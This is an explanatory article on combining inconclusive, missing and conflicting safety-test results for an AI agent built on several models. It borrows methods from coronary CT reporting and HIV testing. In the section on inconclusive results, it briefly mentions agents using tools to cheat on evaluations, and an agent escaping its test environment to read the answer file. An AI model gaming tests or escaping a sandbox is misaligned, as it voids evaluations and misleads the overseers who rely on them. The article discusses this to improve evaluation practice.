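# Combining pass, fail and inconclusive safety evaluations for an agent that runs on several models

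## What the agent loads and what a safety test can report

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task step by step, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little human supervision. Developers and outside evaluators test models for hazards, which are dangerous capabilities or behaviours such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. They mostly test a single model, but many agents run on several.

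Suppose a developer is deciding whether it may release an agent. The agent's base model passed its safety test. Evaluators ran the same test on a fine-tuned version, which the agent uses for part of its work, and the result was inconclusive. The agent also loads an adapter, a small file of extra weights, which the developer tested only by itself and never with the fine-tuned version. No test has ended in a fail.

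Doctors have long faced similar questions when patients take several tests or a result is unclear. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from medicine.

### Base models, fine-tunes and adapters

A base model is a trained model that developers use to make other versions. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. A fine-tune is a version made by training the base model further, which changes its weights. Changing all of them takes a lot of graphics-card memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion weights, so even a model with 8 billion weights needs about 128 GB.

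An adapter avoids most of that cost. Training leaves the original weights alone and learns a small addition to them. In the commonest type, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the addition to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. Jeon, Ha and Kim (2026), in *LRAgent*, write the result as

W = W₀ + AB

where W₀ is the base model's matrix, A has as many rows as W₀ but only r columns, and B has r rows and as many columns as W₀. The number r is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 8, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 65,500. Whole adapters often come to 1–2% of the model's size, according to Li and colleagues, which makes them cheap to store, share and swap.

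The formula also shows that an adapter has no effect without a W₀ to add it to. "The adapter passed" can therefore only mean that it passed on a particular model, and "tested by itself" means tested on the base model with nothing else loaded. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the guide to a toolkit that Apple has since stopped updating, required app developers to train a new adapter for each version of the phone's built-in model. It also advised them to evaluate each adapter on each version, for safety as well as quality.

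The difference between an adapter and a fine-tune is partly in how the changes are stored. A developer can permanently add AB to the model's weights before deployment, leaving no separate adapter file. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the documentation of a large public model-sharing site, explains how uploaders can record that a model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a compressed version or a merger of other models, and name the base model it came from. A company building an agent can use that record to look up the base model's test results, but it would still have no results for the model derived from it.

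Jeon and colleagues give some reason to doubt that so small a file changes little. They trained three adapters on one base model, for the planning, tool-using and answer-revising roles within an agent, and compared part of the model's internal activity on the same text. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the part that came from the shared base was almost identical across roles (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). The adapters' own contributions were small and almost unrelated to one another (0.05), yet they were what made each role work. The experiment measured performance at answering questions, not safety, so it shows only that size is a poor guide to effect.

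### How one agent comes to run several of them

Cost is one reason an agent may run on several models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hands side tasks to helpers, and Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists the model each helper runs on. The helper that searches through code normally uses the same model as the main conversation. If that model is Fable, the helper switches to Opus for people who connect with a Claude subscription but stays on Fable for those who use Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Two smaller helpers run on Sonnet and Haiku, and users can define others and choose their models. Two people using the same product on the same day may therefore be running different sets of models.

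An agent may also run on several models because each is specialised for a task. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) models a small firm whose departments share one base model, with separate adapters for customer support, technical drafting and structured data output. An agent can also swap adapters within one conversation. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes agents that load an adapter to rewrite a prompt or check an answer for invented facts, and may then return to the base model.

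*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, nine of which let users choose among models from different providers. Only four of the 30 had their own system card, a developer's report on tests and safeguards that covers the agent and not just a model inside it. The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety results. The agent in the opening case, with three of its four possible set-ups tested, is probably better documented than most.

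A configuration is a combination of model, adapters and safeguards that the agent can run. Safeguards include input and output filters and limits on which tools the agent may use. The number of configurations grows quickly. With two full models, three adapters and a single set of safeguards, there are eight configurations if the agent loads at most one adapter at a time, and 16 if it can load any combination of adapters.

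The example agent is much smaller. It has one base model, one fine-tune and one adapter that it can load on either, which makes four configurations, all under the same safeguards. The developer has tested the base model alone, the fine-tune alone and the base model with the adapter, but not the fine-tune with the adapter.

### Pass, fail and three ways of being inconclusive

Safety tests are usually tied to a threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that some developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, and how test results will inform release decisions. It gives the example of asking novices to simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and measuring how much access raises their success rate.

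A fail means that the test found the hazard, a pass means that it gave adequate evidence that the hazard is absent or below the threshold, and any other result is inconclusive. The absence of a fail is not enough for a pass, because a test too weak to find anything would never produce a fail.

Medical statisticians have classified inconclusive results since at least 1987, when Simel, Feussner and colleagues published *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*. Their distinctions apply well to safety tests of agents.

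An intermediate result is one that falls near the threshold in a test that worked. Examples are a blood value between the cut-offs for "ill" and "healthy", and a trial in which the model helped novices by roughly the amount the developer set as the limit. Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that repeating such a test should give the same result, apart from random variation. A larger trial may help if the doubt comes from too few participants. Otherwise the evaluators need a sharper test. Some intermediate results still shift the odds a little towards illness or health; doctors call a result indeterminate if it doesn't change the odds at all.

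An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not work, such as a blurred scan or a contaminated sample. AI evaluations can produce such results too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that agents can use their tools to cheat, in which case the score no longer measures the ability the evaluators meant to test. CAISI suggests reading the transcripts of test runs to catch this. Otherwise, evaluators can easily record an uninterpretable result as a valid score.

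A missing result is one that nobody recorded. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) distinguishes it from an uninterpretable result, where someone did perform the test. In the example agent, the configuration that uses the fine-tune with the adapter was not tested, so its result is missing. Missing results are the easiest kind to overlook because a test that nobody ran leaves no report.

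The cause of an inconclusive result matters as much as its kind. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, imagine patients whose lung cancer scans end early. If a patient stops because of claustrophobia, the interruption carries no information about cancer and the hospital can try again. If the patient stops because of shortness of breath, the interruption is a possible sign of disease, and counting it as a positive result may be reasonable. Similarly, a server crash during a test of a model's hacking ability voids the test but carries no information about that ability. An agent that breaks out of the test environment and reads the answer file also voids the test, but evaluators who simply rerun it lose evidence of what the agent can do. Missing results deserve the same suspicion, because a developer may have skipped a test for lack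 of time or because early signs were bad.

Inconclusive results are not rare, at least in medicine. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, part of a guideline on reporting studies of medical tests, cites frequencies of up to 40% for some tests.

### Sensitivity, specificity and prior probability

Even a clear result can be wrong. Mandell's *Understanding Medical Tests and Test Results* illustrates this with a hypothetical dipstick test for urinary infection in 1,000 women, 300 of whom have the infection according to a more reliable laboratory test. A positive result indicates infection, so it corresponds to a fail in a safety test, and a negative result corresponds to a pass.

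| | Infected (hazard present) | Not infected (hazard absent) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (fail) | 213 | 105 | 318 |
| Negative (pass) | 87 | 595 | 682 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of hazardous cases that the test catches, here 213 of 300, or 71%. Specificity is the share of safe cases that it clears, here 595 of 700, or 85%. The prior probability is the probability of the hazard before the test, which is 30% for a woman picked at random from this group. A positive result raises that probability to 67% (213 of 318), and a negative result lowers it to 13% (87 of 682).

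Those last two figures depend heavily on the prior. If only 5% of the women had an infection, a woman who tested positive on the same dipstick would be only 20% likely to be infected, and one who tested negative about 2%. A pass is therefore more reassuring for a fine-tune trained on customer-service replies than for one trained on virology papers, even if the test and the score are identical. The table is also harder to apply to AI. In Mandell's example, a laboratory test established who was really infected, but evaluators seldom have anything comparable for dangerous models, so sensitivity and specificity are often guesses.

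The table has no row for unclear results. Simel and colleagues proposed adding one, which turns four cells into six. Shinkins and colleagues showed how much the handling of these results can matter, using a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in which 15% of the results were valid but unclear. Excluding those patients would have given the scan a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%. Counting their results as positive, because doctors would have sent them for a further examination anyway, gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 83%. Counting an agent's unclear results as fails is the equivalent choice, so blocking every agent with an unclear result would probably block some safe ones too.

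The pairing of "fail" with "positive" also causes confusion once there are several tests. If the agent must pass every test, a single fail is enough to fail it. This is the any-fail rule, which doctors usually call parallel testing. It can be mistaken for the all-fail rule, or serial testing, because "the agent must pass every test" sounds like the medical rule that a patient counts as ill only if every test is positive. Under the all-fail rule, the agent fails only if it fails every test, so one pass clears it.

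When a test can only pass or fail, "must pass every test" and "one fail fails the whole" are the same rule. They differ when a test can also be inconclusive. The agent awaiting release, for example, has not failed any test but has not passed them all. One response is the worst-verdict rule, which gives the whole agent the worst verdict from any of its tests, with fail worse than inconclusive and inconclusive worse than pass. The agent's overall verdict is then inconclusive, which is accurate, but someone still has to decide whether to release it.

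### Several tests of one model, or one test on each of several

Suppose evaluators run three different tests for the same hazard on the fine-tune. The fine-tune either has the hazard or does not, so if it fails one test and passes another, one of those results is wrong. A good second test can show that a fail on the first was a false alarm.

Suppose evaluators run one test on each of three configurations. A pass for the base model and a fail for the fine-tune can both be correct, because the further training may have created the hazard. Since the two models are related, the base model's pass may lower the prior probability that the fine-tune has the hazard, but how far depends on what fine-tuning does to models in practice. The pass cannot show that the fine-tune's fail was a mistake.

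Testing more configurations can also raise the chance of a false alarm. Mandell warns that if a healthy person takes blood tests for 12 different diseases, each with a specificity of 95%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. The same arithmetic applies to an agent with 12 safe configurations, one test on each and an any-fail rule. It assumes that the tests err independently, which is doubtful for configurations built on the same base model. A badly worded question that produces a wrong result on the base model may well do so on every version of it. In the extreme case, all 12 tests err together and the chance of a false alarm stays at 5%, but the tests also miss hazards together, so 12 passes are no better evidence of safety than one.

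Real agents often have both problems at once, with several tests on one configuration and none on another. A later pass can reasonably overrule an earlier fail when both tests covered the same configuration. But if the pass came from a different configuration, the agent can still load the one that failed.

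## Coronary CT scans: one patient, many vessel segments, some unreadable

Coronary CT angiography is an X-ray scan of the arteries that feed the heart muscle. A nurse injects a dye that shows up on X-rays, the scanner circles the chest, and software builds a three-dimensional picture of the arteries. A standard scheme divides the arteries into 18 segments, though some people lack one or more of them. For each segment, a radiologist judges whether the artery has narrowed by at least half its diameter, which may be enough to restrict the blood supply.

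Radiologists can't read every segment. The beating heart blurs the image, and calcium in an artery wall looks larger than it is and can hide the channel beside it. The patient's doctor still needs one answer, usually about whether to order conventional angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the arteries and injects the dye directly. That procedure is more invasive but more reliable, so researchers use it to check the CT scan.

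### From segments to patients

A small share of unreadable segments can affect most patients. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Evaluability of Dedicated Non-ECG-Gated Coronary CT Angiography*, studied 320 patients at a hospital in Hangzhou who were scanned without the electrodes usually used to time images to the heartbeat. Radiologists could read 90.3% of the 3,739 segments, yet 63.1% of patients had at least one unreadable segment. If failures were independent, that figure would have been about 70%, given nearly 12 segments per patient. It was a little lower because unreadable segments tend to occur together in the same patients.

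So it matters how the hospital counts unreadable segments. If it counted them all as narrowed, at least 202 of the 320 patients would need further tests. If it counted them all as clear, doctors would reassure some patients about stretches of artery that nobody could read. Excluding every patient with an unreadable segment would leave only 118 patients.

Radiologists combine segment results using a shared reporting system called CAD-RADS. Most sites in the United States and around the world use it routinely, according to *CAD-RADS 2.0* (2022), which defines the current version. The patient's category normally comes from the worst narrowing in any segment. When a segment is unreadable, the category depends on the readable ones, according to Radiology Assistant's *Coronary Artery Disease-Reporting and Data System 2.0*. If no readable segment has narrowed by 50% or more, the category is N, for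 non-diagnostic, and the radiologist gives no grade. If a readable segment has narrowed that much, the category is 3/N, which records both the narrowing and the unreadable segment. In the summary table of the University of Washington's *CAD-RADS classification of coronary artery disease*, N means that the scan cannot exclude obstructive disease and that the patient may need another evaluation.

This is the worst-verdict rule. A narrowing in one segment justifies a follow-up whatever the unreadable segment contains, but clear segments don't show that the unreadable one is also clear. By the same reasoning, the example agent would be in category N because it has no fails and one untested configuration.

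The comparison with an agent has limits. A cardiologist can settle a doubtful scan with conventional angiography, but evaluators seldom have a comparable way to establish whether a model is dangerous. Unlike doctors, who can't remove an unreadable segment of artery, developers can remove the untested configuration by stopping the agent from loading its adapter on the fine-tune.

The parts of an agent also affect one another. A patient whose artery segments are all readable and clear has no narrowing, but a fine-tune and an adapter can each pass alone and still produce a hazard together. A segment is therefore better compared to a configuration than to a separate file.

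### A table with a row for unreadable scans

To find out how accurate the scan is, researchers give the same patients a CT scan and conventional angiography and compare the results. Here is the six-cell table from *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, with invented figures for 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have a narrowed artery:

| CT result | Narrowed artery | No narrowing | Total |
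|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 360 | 60 | 420 |
| Unreadable | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Negative | 10 | 480 | 490 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Simel and colleagues also defined the yield of a test as the share of patients who get a positive or negative result, whether or not it is correct. Here the yield is 910 of 1,000, or 91%. Yield can differ between ill and healthy patients, and here it is 92.5% for the ill and 90% for the healthy.

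Researchers can leave out the 90 unreadable scans, count them all as positive, count them all as negative, or count them all as errors. The last method, called intention to diagnose, treats an unreadable scan of an ill patient as a false negative and an unreadable scan of a healthy patient as a false positive.

| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 360/370 = 97.3% | 480/540 = 88.9% | 840/910 = 92.3% |
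| Counted as positive | 390/400 = 97.5% | 480/600 = 80.0% | 870/1,000 = 87.0% |
| Counted as negative | 360/400 = 90.0% | 540/600 = 90.0% | 900/1,000 = 90.0% |
| Counted against the test | 360/400 = 90.0% | 480/600 = 80.0% | 840/1,000 = 84.0% |

Biswas, in *Diagnostic devices with intermediate/gray zone output*, shows how the first and last rows are related. Sensitivity under intention to diagnose equals sensitivity among readable scans multiplied by the yield among ill patients, here 97.3% × 92.5% = 90%. The corresponding calculation for specificity is 88.9% × 90% = 80%. The method therefore lowers a test's score in proportion to how often its results are inconclusive.

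A clinic could adopt either of the middle two rows as a policy. It could refer every patient with an unreadable scan for conventional angiography, which would mean 60 more healthy people having an invasive procedure. Or it could send all of these patients home, including 30 who are ill. No clinic could follow intention to diagnose as a policy, because it would have to send home every ill patient with an unreadable scan and refer every healthy one. The method gives a pessimistic score for the test but doesn't determine what to do with the patient. The opposite extreme, counting every unreadable scan as correct, gives a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 90%, and is also impossible to follow as a policy.

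Intention to diagnose counts an unreadable result in an ill patient as a false negative, but two papers state this the wrong way round. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) at one point counts these patients as false positives, and *The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) has the same reversal. This can't be right, because a false positive is by definition a healthy person, and Ma and colleagues give the correct version later in their paper. The EQUATOR Network illustrates the correct version with a study of appendicitis in which researchers counted an unclear result in a patient with the disease as negative.

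### Putting the unreadable scans back

In the doctoral thesis *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, Schütz (2013) measured how much this choice had affected published research. The thesis builds on a 2012 *BMJ* meta-analysis that Schütz wrote with Schlattmann and Dewey. They found 120 studies, with 10,287 patients in total, that had compared coronary CT with conventional angiography in every patient.

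According to Landsheer's summary, 109 of the 120 studies had unreadable results, and 20 studies did not make clear how they turned unreadable segments into a result for the patient. The rest used different methods. Some left the unreadable results out, some counted them as positive or as negative, and some used intention to diagnose. Schütz and colleagues worked from the published papers, so they depended on how each study had handled this step. Only 26 studies, with 2,298 patients, reported enough to fill in all six cells.

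For those 26, Schütz and colleagues compared the usual four-cell analysis with a six-cell analysis by intention to diagnose. Pooled sensitivity fell from 98.2% to 92.7%, so the share of ill patients without a correct positive result rose from about 2% to about 7%.

They also reported likelihood ratios, which measure how far a result should shift the odds of disease. A ratio closer to 1 means a less informative result. The ratio for a positive scan fell from 9.1 to 4.4, and the ratio for a negative scan rose from 0.02 to 0.09. For a patient with an even chance of disease before the scan, these changes would lower the probability of disease after a positive scan from 90% to 81% and raise it after a negative scan from 2% to 8%. The ratios also imply that specificity fell from roughly 89% to 79%.

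Ma and colleagues later re-analysed the same 26 studies with a slightly different statistical model and estimated accuracy under all four methods:

| Unreadable scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted against the test | 91.7% | 76.2% |

The pattern matches the invented example. Counting unreadable scans as positive lowers specificity by about 11 points and barely lowers sensitivity, while counting them as negative lowers sensitivity by about 6 points. These are large differences for a choice that went unexplained in many papers. The differences may not hold for the other 94 studies, because researchers who report their unreadable scans in full may differ in other ways from those who don't.

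### When leaving results out biases the answer

Ma and colleagues state precisely when it is safe to leave out unreadable scans. Let D = 1 mean that the patient is ill, T = 1 that the scan is or would have been positive, and M = 1 that it is unreadable. Leaving out unreadable scans measures

P(T = 1 | D = 1, M = 0)

which is the chance of a positive result among ill patients with readable scans. Researchers want P(T = 1 | D = 1), the chance among all ill patients. The two are equal if, among ill patients, being unreadable has nothing to do with what the result would have been. The same condition among healthy patients protects specificity.

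A urine sample contaminated by accident meets the condition. So does a test that fails more often in healthy people than in ill ones, as long as the failures within each group are unrelated to the result. In that case, leaving out the people without a result doesn't bias sensitivity or specificity, but it does bias the probability that a person with a positive result is ill, because it changes the proportion who are ill. Ma and colleagues simulated a test that gave no result for 10% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Leaving those patients out overstated the frequency of the disease by almost a tenth and made a positive result look somewhat more reliable than it was.

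The condition fails if the hard-to-read scans are also the ones readers would get wrong. In the invented example, leaving out the 30 unreadable ill patients amounts to assuming that the scan would have caught 29 of them, the same share as among readable scans. Suppose instead that heavy calcium had hidden their arteries and a radiologist forced to decide would have caught only 20. Sensitivity would then be 380 of 400, or 95%. If the same radiologist would have cleared only 30 of the 60 healthy patients with unreadable scans, specificity would be 510 of 600, or 85%. Both figures are lower than those for the readable scans alone but higher than those from intention to diagnose.

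There is good evidence that unreadable segments in heart scans do not occur at random. Wang and colleagues found that radiologists could not read 6.6% of segments without calcium and 25.7% of severely calcified ones. After adjustment for heart rate, vessel size and other factors, severe calcification multiplied the odds of an unreadable segment by 6.5. Each additional 10 heartbeats per minute raised the odds by about half. Calcium is often part of the deposits that narrow arteries, and it probably makes errors more likely in segments that are barely readable.

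Still, we can't estimate the size of the bias from this study. None of the patients had a conventional angiogram that met the study's matching rules within three months of the scan, so nobody knows how many of the unreadable segments had narrowed. The same two radiologists also judged calcification and readability in one sitting, which could have strengthened the apparent link between the two.

An unreadable result does not necessarily indicate disease, even in patients with a lot of calcium. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography in Ruling Out Significant Coronary Artery Disease* examined 285 vessels in candidates for a replacement heart valve, and 78 were unreadable. Including them lowered overall accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%. The share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%, as it would if the researchers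 had counted the unreadable vessels as positive. If they did, the published percentages imply that about 8 of the 78 had narrowed, a slightly lower rate than among the readable vessels.

In the 26 studies, too, patients with unreadable scans seem to have been somewhat healthier than the rest, although the margins of error are wide. Ma and colleagues estimated that 49.3% of patients were ill when they left out the unreadable scans and 47.8% when they included them. The difference may come from how the studies combined segment results into one result per patient. If a study used a rule like the one in CAD-RADS, an ill patient with a visible narrowing would count as positive despite an unreadable segment elsewhere. Only patients with no visible narrowing would be counted as unreadable, and more of them would be healthy. The rule for combining segments can therefore change how likely a patient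 with an unreadable result is to be ill.

### Does intention to diagnose understate accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that intention to diagnose overcorrects. They simulated 5,000 meta-analyses of a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%, and made 10% of results unreadable at random. Leaving those results out gave almost exactly the true values. Intention to diagnose gave estimates about 12% too low, or a sensitivity of about 61% and a specificity of about 79%. Landsheer also says the method tends to understate accuracy.

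The objection is sound when the purpose is to tell a patient with a clear negative scan how often such scans are wrong. For that, the 2% in the earlier example is a better guide than the 8%, which includes ill patients whose scans nobody could read. But the simulation can't show that exclusion is safe for heart scans, because Ma and colleagues assumed that whether a scan is unreadable doesn't depend on what its result would have been. When it does depend on that, they say, the size and even the direction of the bias are hard to predict. Their own model, which treats unreadable scans as missing data, estimated a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.5% for the 26 studies. These estimates are almost identical to those obtained by leaving the scans out, but the model relies on the same assumption.

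A hospital deciding whether to buy a scanner, by contrast, wants to know how many of the patients it scans will get a correct answer. For that purpose, an unreadable scan is a failure. In the simulated test, 10% of ill patients got no result and the scan caught 70% of the others, so 63% of all ill patients got a correct positive. An estimate of about 61% is therefore about 9 percentage points too low for the share of ill patients the test catches when it gives a result, but only about 2 points too low for the share of all ill patients it catches.

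Intention to diagnose also penalises a test for faults that engineers may later fix. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing for the diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease*, a meta-analysis that used a conservative count of this kind, included 14 studies with older scanners. Those studies produced most of the unreadable results and lowered the scan's overall figures. A pooled estimate can therefore understate a newer scanner's performance, even if it was accurate for the scanners in the original studies.

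### What to report and what to do

No single count suits every purpose, so readers need the numbers used to calculate it. Under STARD, the reporting standard for studies of medical tests, researchers should state how they handled unclear results. In its explanation of this item, the EQUATOR Network also encourages them to report how often and why such results occurred, for both the new test and the reference test. It warns that ignoring unclear results can bias accuracy estimates if those results do not occur at random.

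Many studies have not met that standard. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews that had checked compliance in 1,156 studies, and only 35% of the studies had reported unclear results adequately. The figure ranged from 0% to 66% across reviews, perhaps partly because reviewers interpreted the item differently.

Simel and colleagues put every unclear result in the extra row. Shinkins and colleagues would reserve that row for valid results that are neither positive nor negative, and report uninterpretable and missing results separately, with their causes. An unreadable artery segment would then stay out of the table. Reporting the cause is useful because it often determines the remedy. Doctors can slow a fast heartbeat with a drug and scan again, but calcium will still be there in a second scan. Anyone who repeats a test must also decide how to combine the results. HIV testing has fixed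 rules for this.

Shinkins and colleagues do allow researchers to leave out some results. In their bladder cancer example, five of 747 scans failed for technical reasons unrelated to the disease, and the researchers excluded those five but still reported them. Counting the 111 valid but unclear scans as positive, however, cut the share of positive results that were correct from 99% to 58%. For valid but unclear results, Shinkins and colleagues advise counting them in the way that matches what doctors will do with the patient.

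That leaves the question of what doctors should do. Biswas, drawing on Simel and colleagues, gives a formula for the point at which it becomes worth treating patients with an unclear result as if they were positive:

p > 1 / (1 + (B/R) × L)

Here p is the probability of disease before the test, B is the benefit of treating an ill patient and R is the harm of treating a healthy one. L is the likelihood ratio of an unclear result, which is the share of ill patients who get one divided by the share of healthy patients who do. In the invented example, 7.5% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones had unreadable scans, so L is 0.75. The probability of disease in that group is 40%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 13%, so the clinic should refer patients with unreadable scans. If benefit and harm are equal, the threshold is 57%, so the clinic should not refer them based on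 the scan alone.

The same trade-off applies to an agent with an unclear test result, where B is the benefit of blocking a dangerous agent and R is the harm of blocking a safe one. The difficulty is estimating L, which a hospital can do by giving conventional angiography to patients with unreadable scans. Developers would need to know how often tests come out unclear for dangerous agents and for safe ones, and they lose part of that data if they drop unclear results from their records.

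## HIV testing: combining several tests of the same condition

HIV clinics run up to three different tests on one person, and the results sometimes conflict. A false positive can start someone on lifelong treatment for a virus they don't have, and a false negative leaves an infected person untreated and able to infect others. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore specifies what a clinic should conclude from every possible sequence of results. The current rules are in its *Consolidated guidelines on differentiated HIV testing services* (2024).

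### From the first test to a diagnosis

The tests mainly detect antibodies that the body makes against the virus. For anyone older than 18 months, the clinic uses three different products in a fixed order:

| First test | Second test | Next step | Reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Not needed | None | Negative |
| Positive | Positive | Third test is positive | Positive |
| Positive | Positive | Third test is negative | Inconclusive, retest in 14 days |
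| Positive | Negative | Repeat of first test is negative | Negative |
| Positive | Negative | Repeat of first test is positive | Inconclusive, retest in 14 days |

The first test has to be the most sensitive, because a negative result on it ends the testing. It will give some false positives, which the other two tests should catch. WHO asks for a specificity of at least 98% for the first test and at least 99% for the other two.

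When the first two tests conflict, WHO advises against using a third to decide the result. The clinic repeats the first test instead. If the repeat is also positive, the clinic reports the status as inconclusive, because the second test did not confirm the positive result. WHO (2015) did have clinics run a third test after a conflict, but a positive third test still led only to an inconclusive status.

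A repeat takes place during the same visit, while a retest means going through the whole sequence again at a new visit with a new sample. The 14-day wait gives someone infected recently more time to make enough antibodies to react on every test. If the retest is also inconclusive, the clinic reports the person as negative. This carries some risk because, as WHO notes, people with advanced HIV can also get inconclusive results when their damaged immune systems make fewer antibodies.

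People diagnosed with HIV are also retested before they start treatment, ideally at a different site. The retest can reveal swapped samples and recording errors, which three tests on one mislabelled sample would not.

### Why one positive result is not enough

HIV is rare among the people who take these tests, so even an accurate test produces many false alarms for each true case. ASLM's *Evidence and rationale for using WHO HIV testing strategies and algorithm* (2023), a presentation published by the African Society for Laboratory Medicine, gives the arithmetic for 100,000 people and tests with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 98%:

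| Share infected | Positives in a row | Infected people | Uninfected people | Share of positives that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 990 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 980 | 40 | 96% |
| 1% | 3 | 970 | 0.8 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 99 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 98 | 40 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 97 | 0.8 | 99.1% |

Each further test misses 1% of the remaining infected people and rules out 98% of the remaining false positives. WHO wants at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct. Until 2019, it considered two positive results enough in countries where more than 5% of people had HIV. But as more infected people learned their status, a smaller share of those still coming for tests were infected, so two positive results became less reliable.

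Malawi decided to switch to three tests in 2019. Its planners had projected that by 2025 only 1.5% of tests would find HIV, and that 97% of diagnoses based on two positives would then be correct. According to an analysis led by the health ministry, the change prevented at least 371 misdiagnoses in selected clinics in 2023.

The third test adds little to the total cost because few people need it. In a model reported in WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023), with 1% of people infected, adding it raised the cost of testing 100,000 people from $365,198 to $366,830. False positives fell from 47 to about one, while false negatives rose from 10 to 12. Inconclusive results roughly doubled, from 41 to 87. The model treated some conflicting results differently from the current rules, so the number of inconclusive results in practice may differ.

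### The all-fail and any-fail formulas

A positive result corresponds to a fail, so an HIV diagnosis follows the all-fail rule. The accuracy of this rule and of the any-fail rule is easy to calculate for two tests that err independently, meaning that among ill people one test's result does not help predict the other's, and likewise among healthy people. The two tests have sensitivities Se₁ and Se₂ and specificities Sp₁ and Sp₂.

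Under the all-fail rule, the tests catch an ill person only if both are positive, so the two sensitivities multiply. A healthy person gets a false alarm only if both tests are wrong:

sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

Under the any-fail rule, the tests miss an ill person only if both miss, and clear a healthy person only if both are negative:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂)

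specificity = Sp₁ × Sp₂

Suppose test A has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and test B has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The last two columns show the mistakes among 10,000 people, 1% of whom are ill.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ill people missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 90% | 90% | 10 | 990 |
| B alone | 80% | 95% | 20 | 495 |
| Any-fail | 98% | 85.5% | 2 | 1,436 |
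| All-fail | 72% | 99.5% | 28 | 50 |

The all-fail rule makes far fewer mistakes than the any-fail rule in this group. If half of the 10,000 people were ill, the all-fail rule would make 1,425 mistakes and the any-fail rule 825. The two rules make the same number of mistakes when 35% of people are ill.

The choice of rule depends on how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, as well as on how rare the condition is. If missing an ill person were 60 times as bad as a false alarm, the any-fail rule would be better even with 1% of people ill. The all-fail rule works for HIV clinics partly because each of their tests misses so few infected people.

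### When to run the tests

Medicine usually calls the any-fail rule parallel testing and the all-fail rule serial testing, but either rule can be used with either timing. A clinic can run two tests together and still require both to be positive, or run them one after the other and act on a single positive. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2024) shows that under either rule, the timing affects only the number of tests, not sensitivity or specificity.

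Running both A and B on 10,000 people takes 20,000 tests. Suppose 1% of them are ill and the clinic runs A first. Under the all-fail rule it can stop after any negative, so it needs about 11,100 tests. Under the any-fail rule it can stop only after a positive, so it needs about 18,900. Starting with B would reduce the all-fail total to about 10,600, because B gives fewer positives.

In surveys of COVID-19 antibodies, researchers in Vienna ran up to three tests in sequence and required all of them to be positive, while researchers in Santiago ran four tests together and counted anyone with at least one positive result as positive.

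Timing can still affect accuracy if one result influences how someone reads the next. A radiologist who knows that the first scan was positive may look harder at the second, which makes the two results dependent.

### Tests that make the same mistakes

Independence is often the weakest assumption in these calculations. Covariance measures how far two tests depart from it. Among ill people it is

c = P(both positive | ill) − Se₁ × Se₂

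If the two tests tend to catch and miss the same infected people, c, the covariance between their results among infected people, is positive. A positive c raises the sensitivity of the all-fail rule to Se₁ × Se₂ + c and lowers that of the any-fail rule to 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) − c. Similarly, a positive covariance d among healthy people raises the specificity of the any-fail rule by d and lowers that of the all-fail rule by d.

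*Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, part of the documentation for the statistics package epiR, gives an example in which researchers ran two tests for infectious anaemia on 176 infected salmon. One test detected 78.4% of the infections and the other 92.6%. If the tests had erred independently, both would have missed about three fish, and the any-fail rule would have had a sensitivity of 98.4%. Both tests actually missed nine fish, so the sensitivity was 94.9%. A covariance of only 0.035 between the tests was enough to triple the number of infected fish that both missed.

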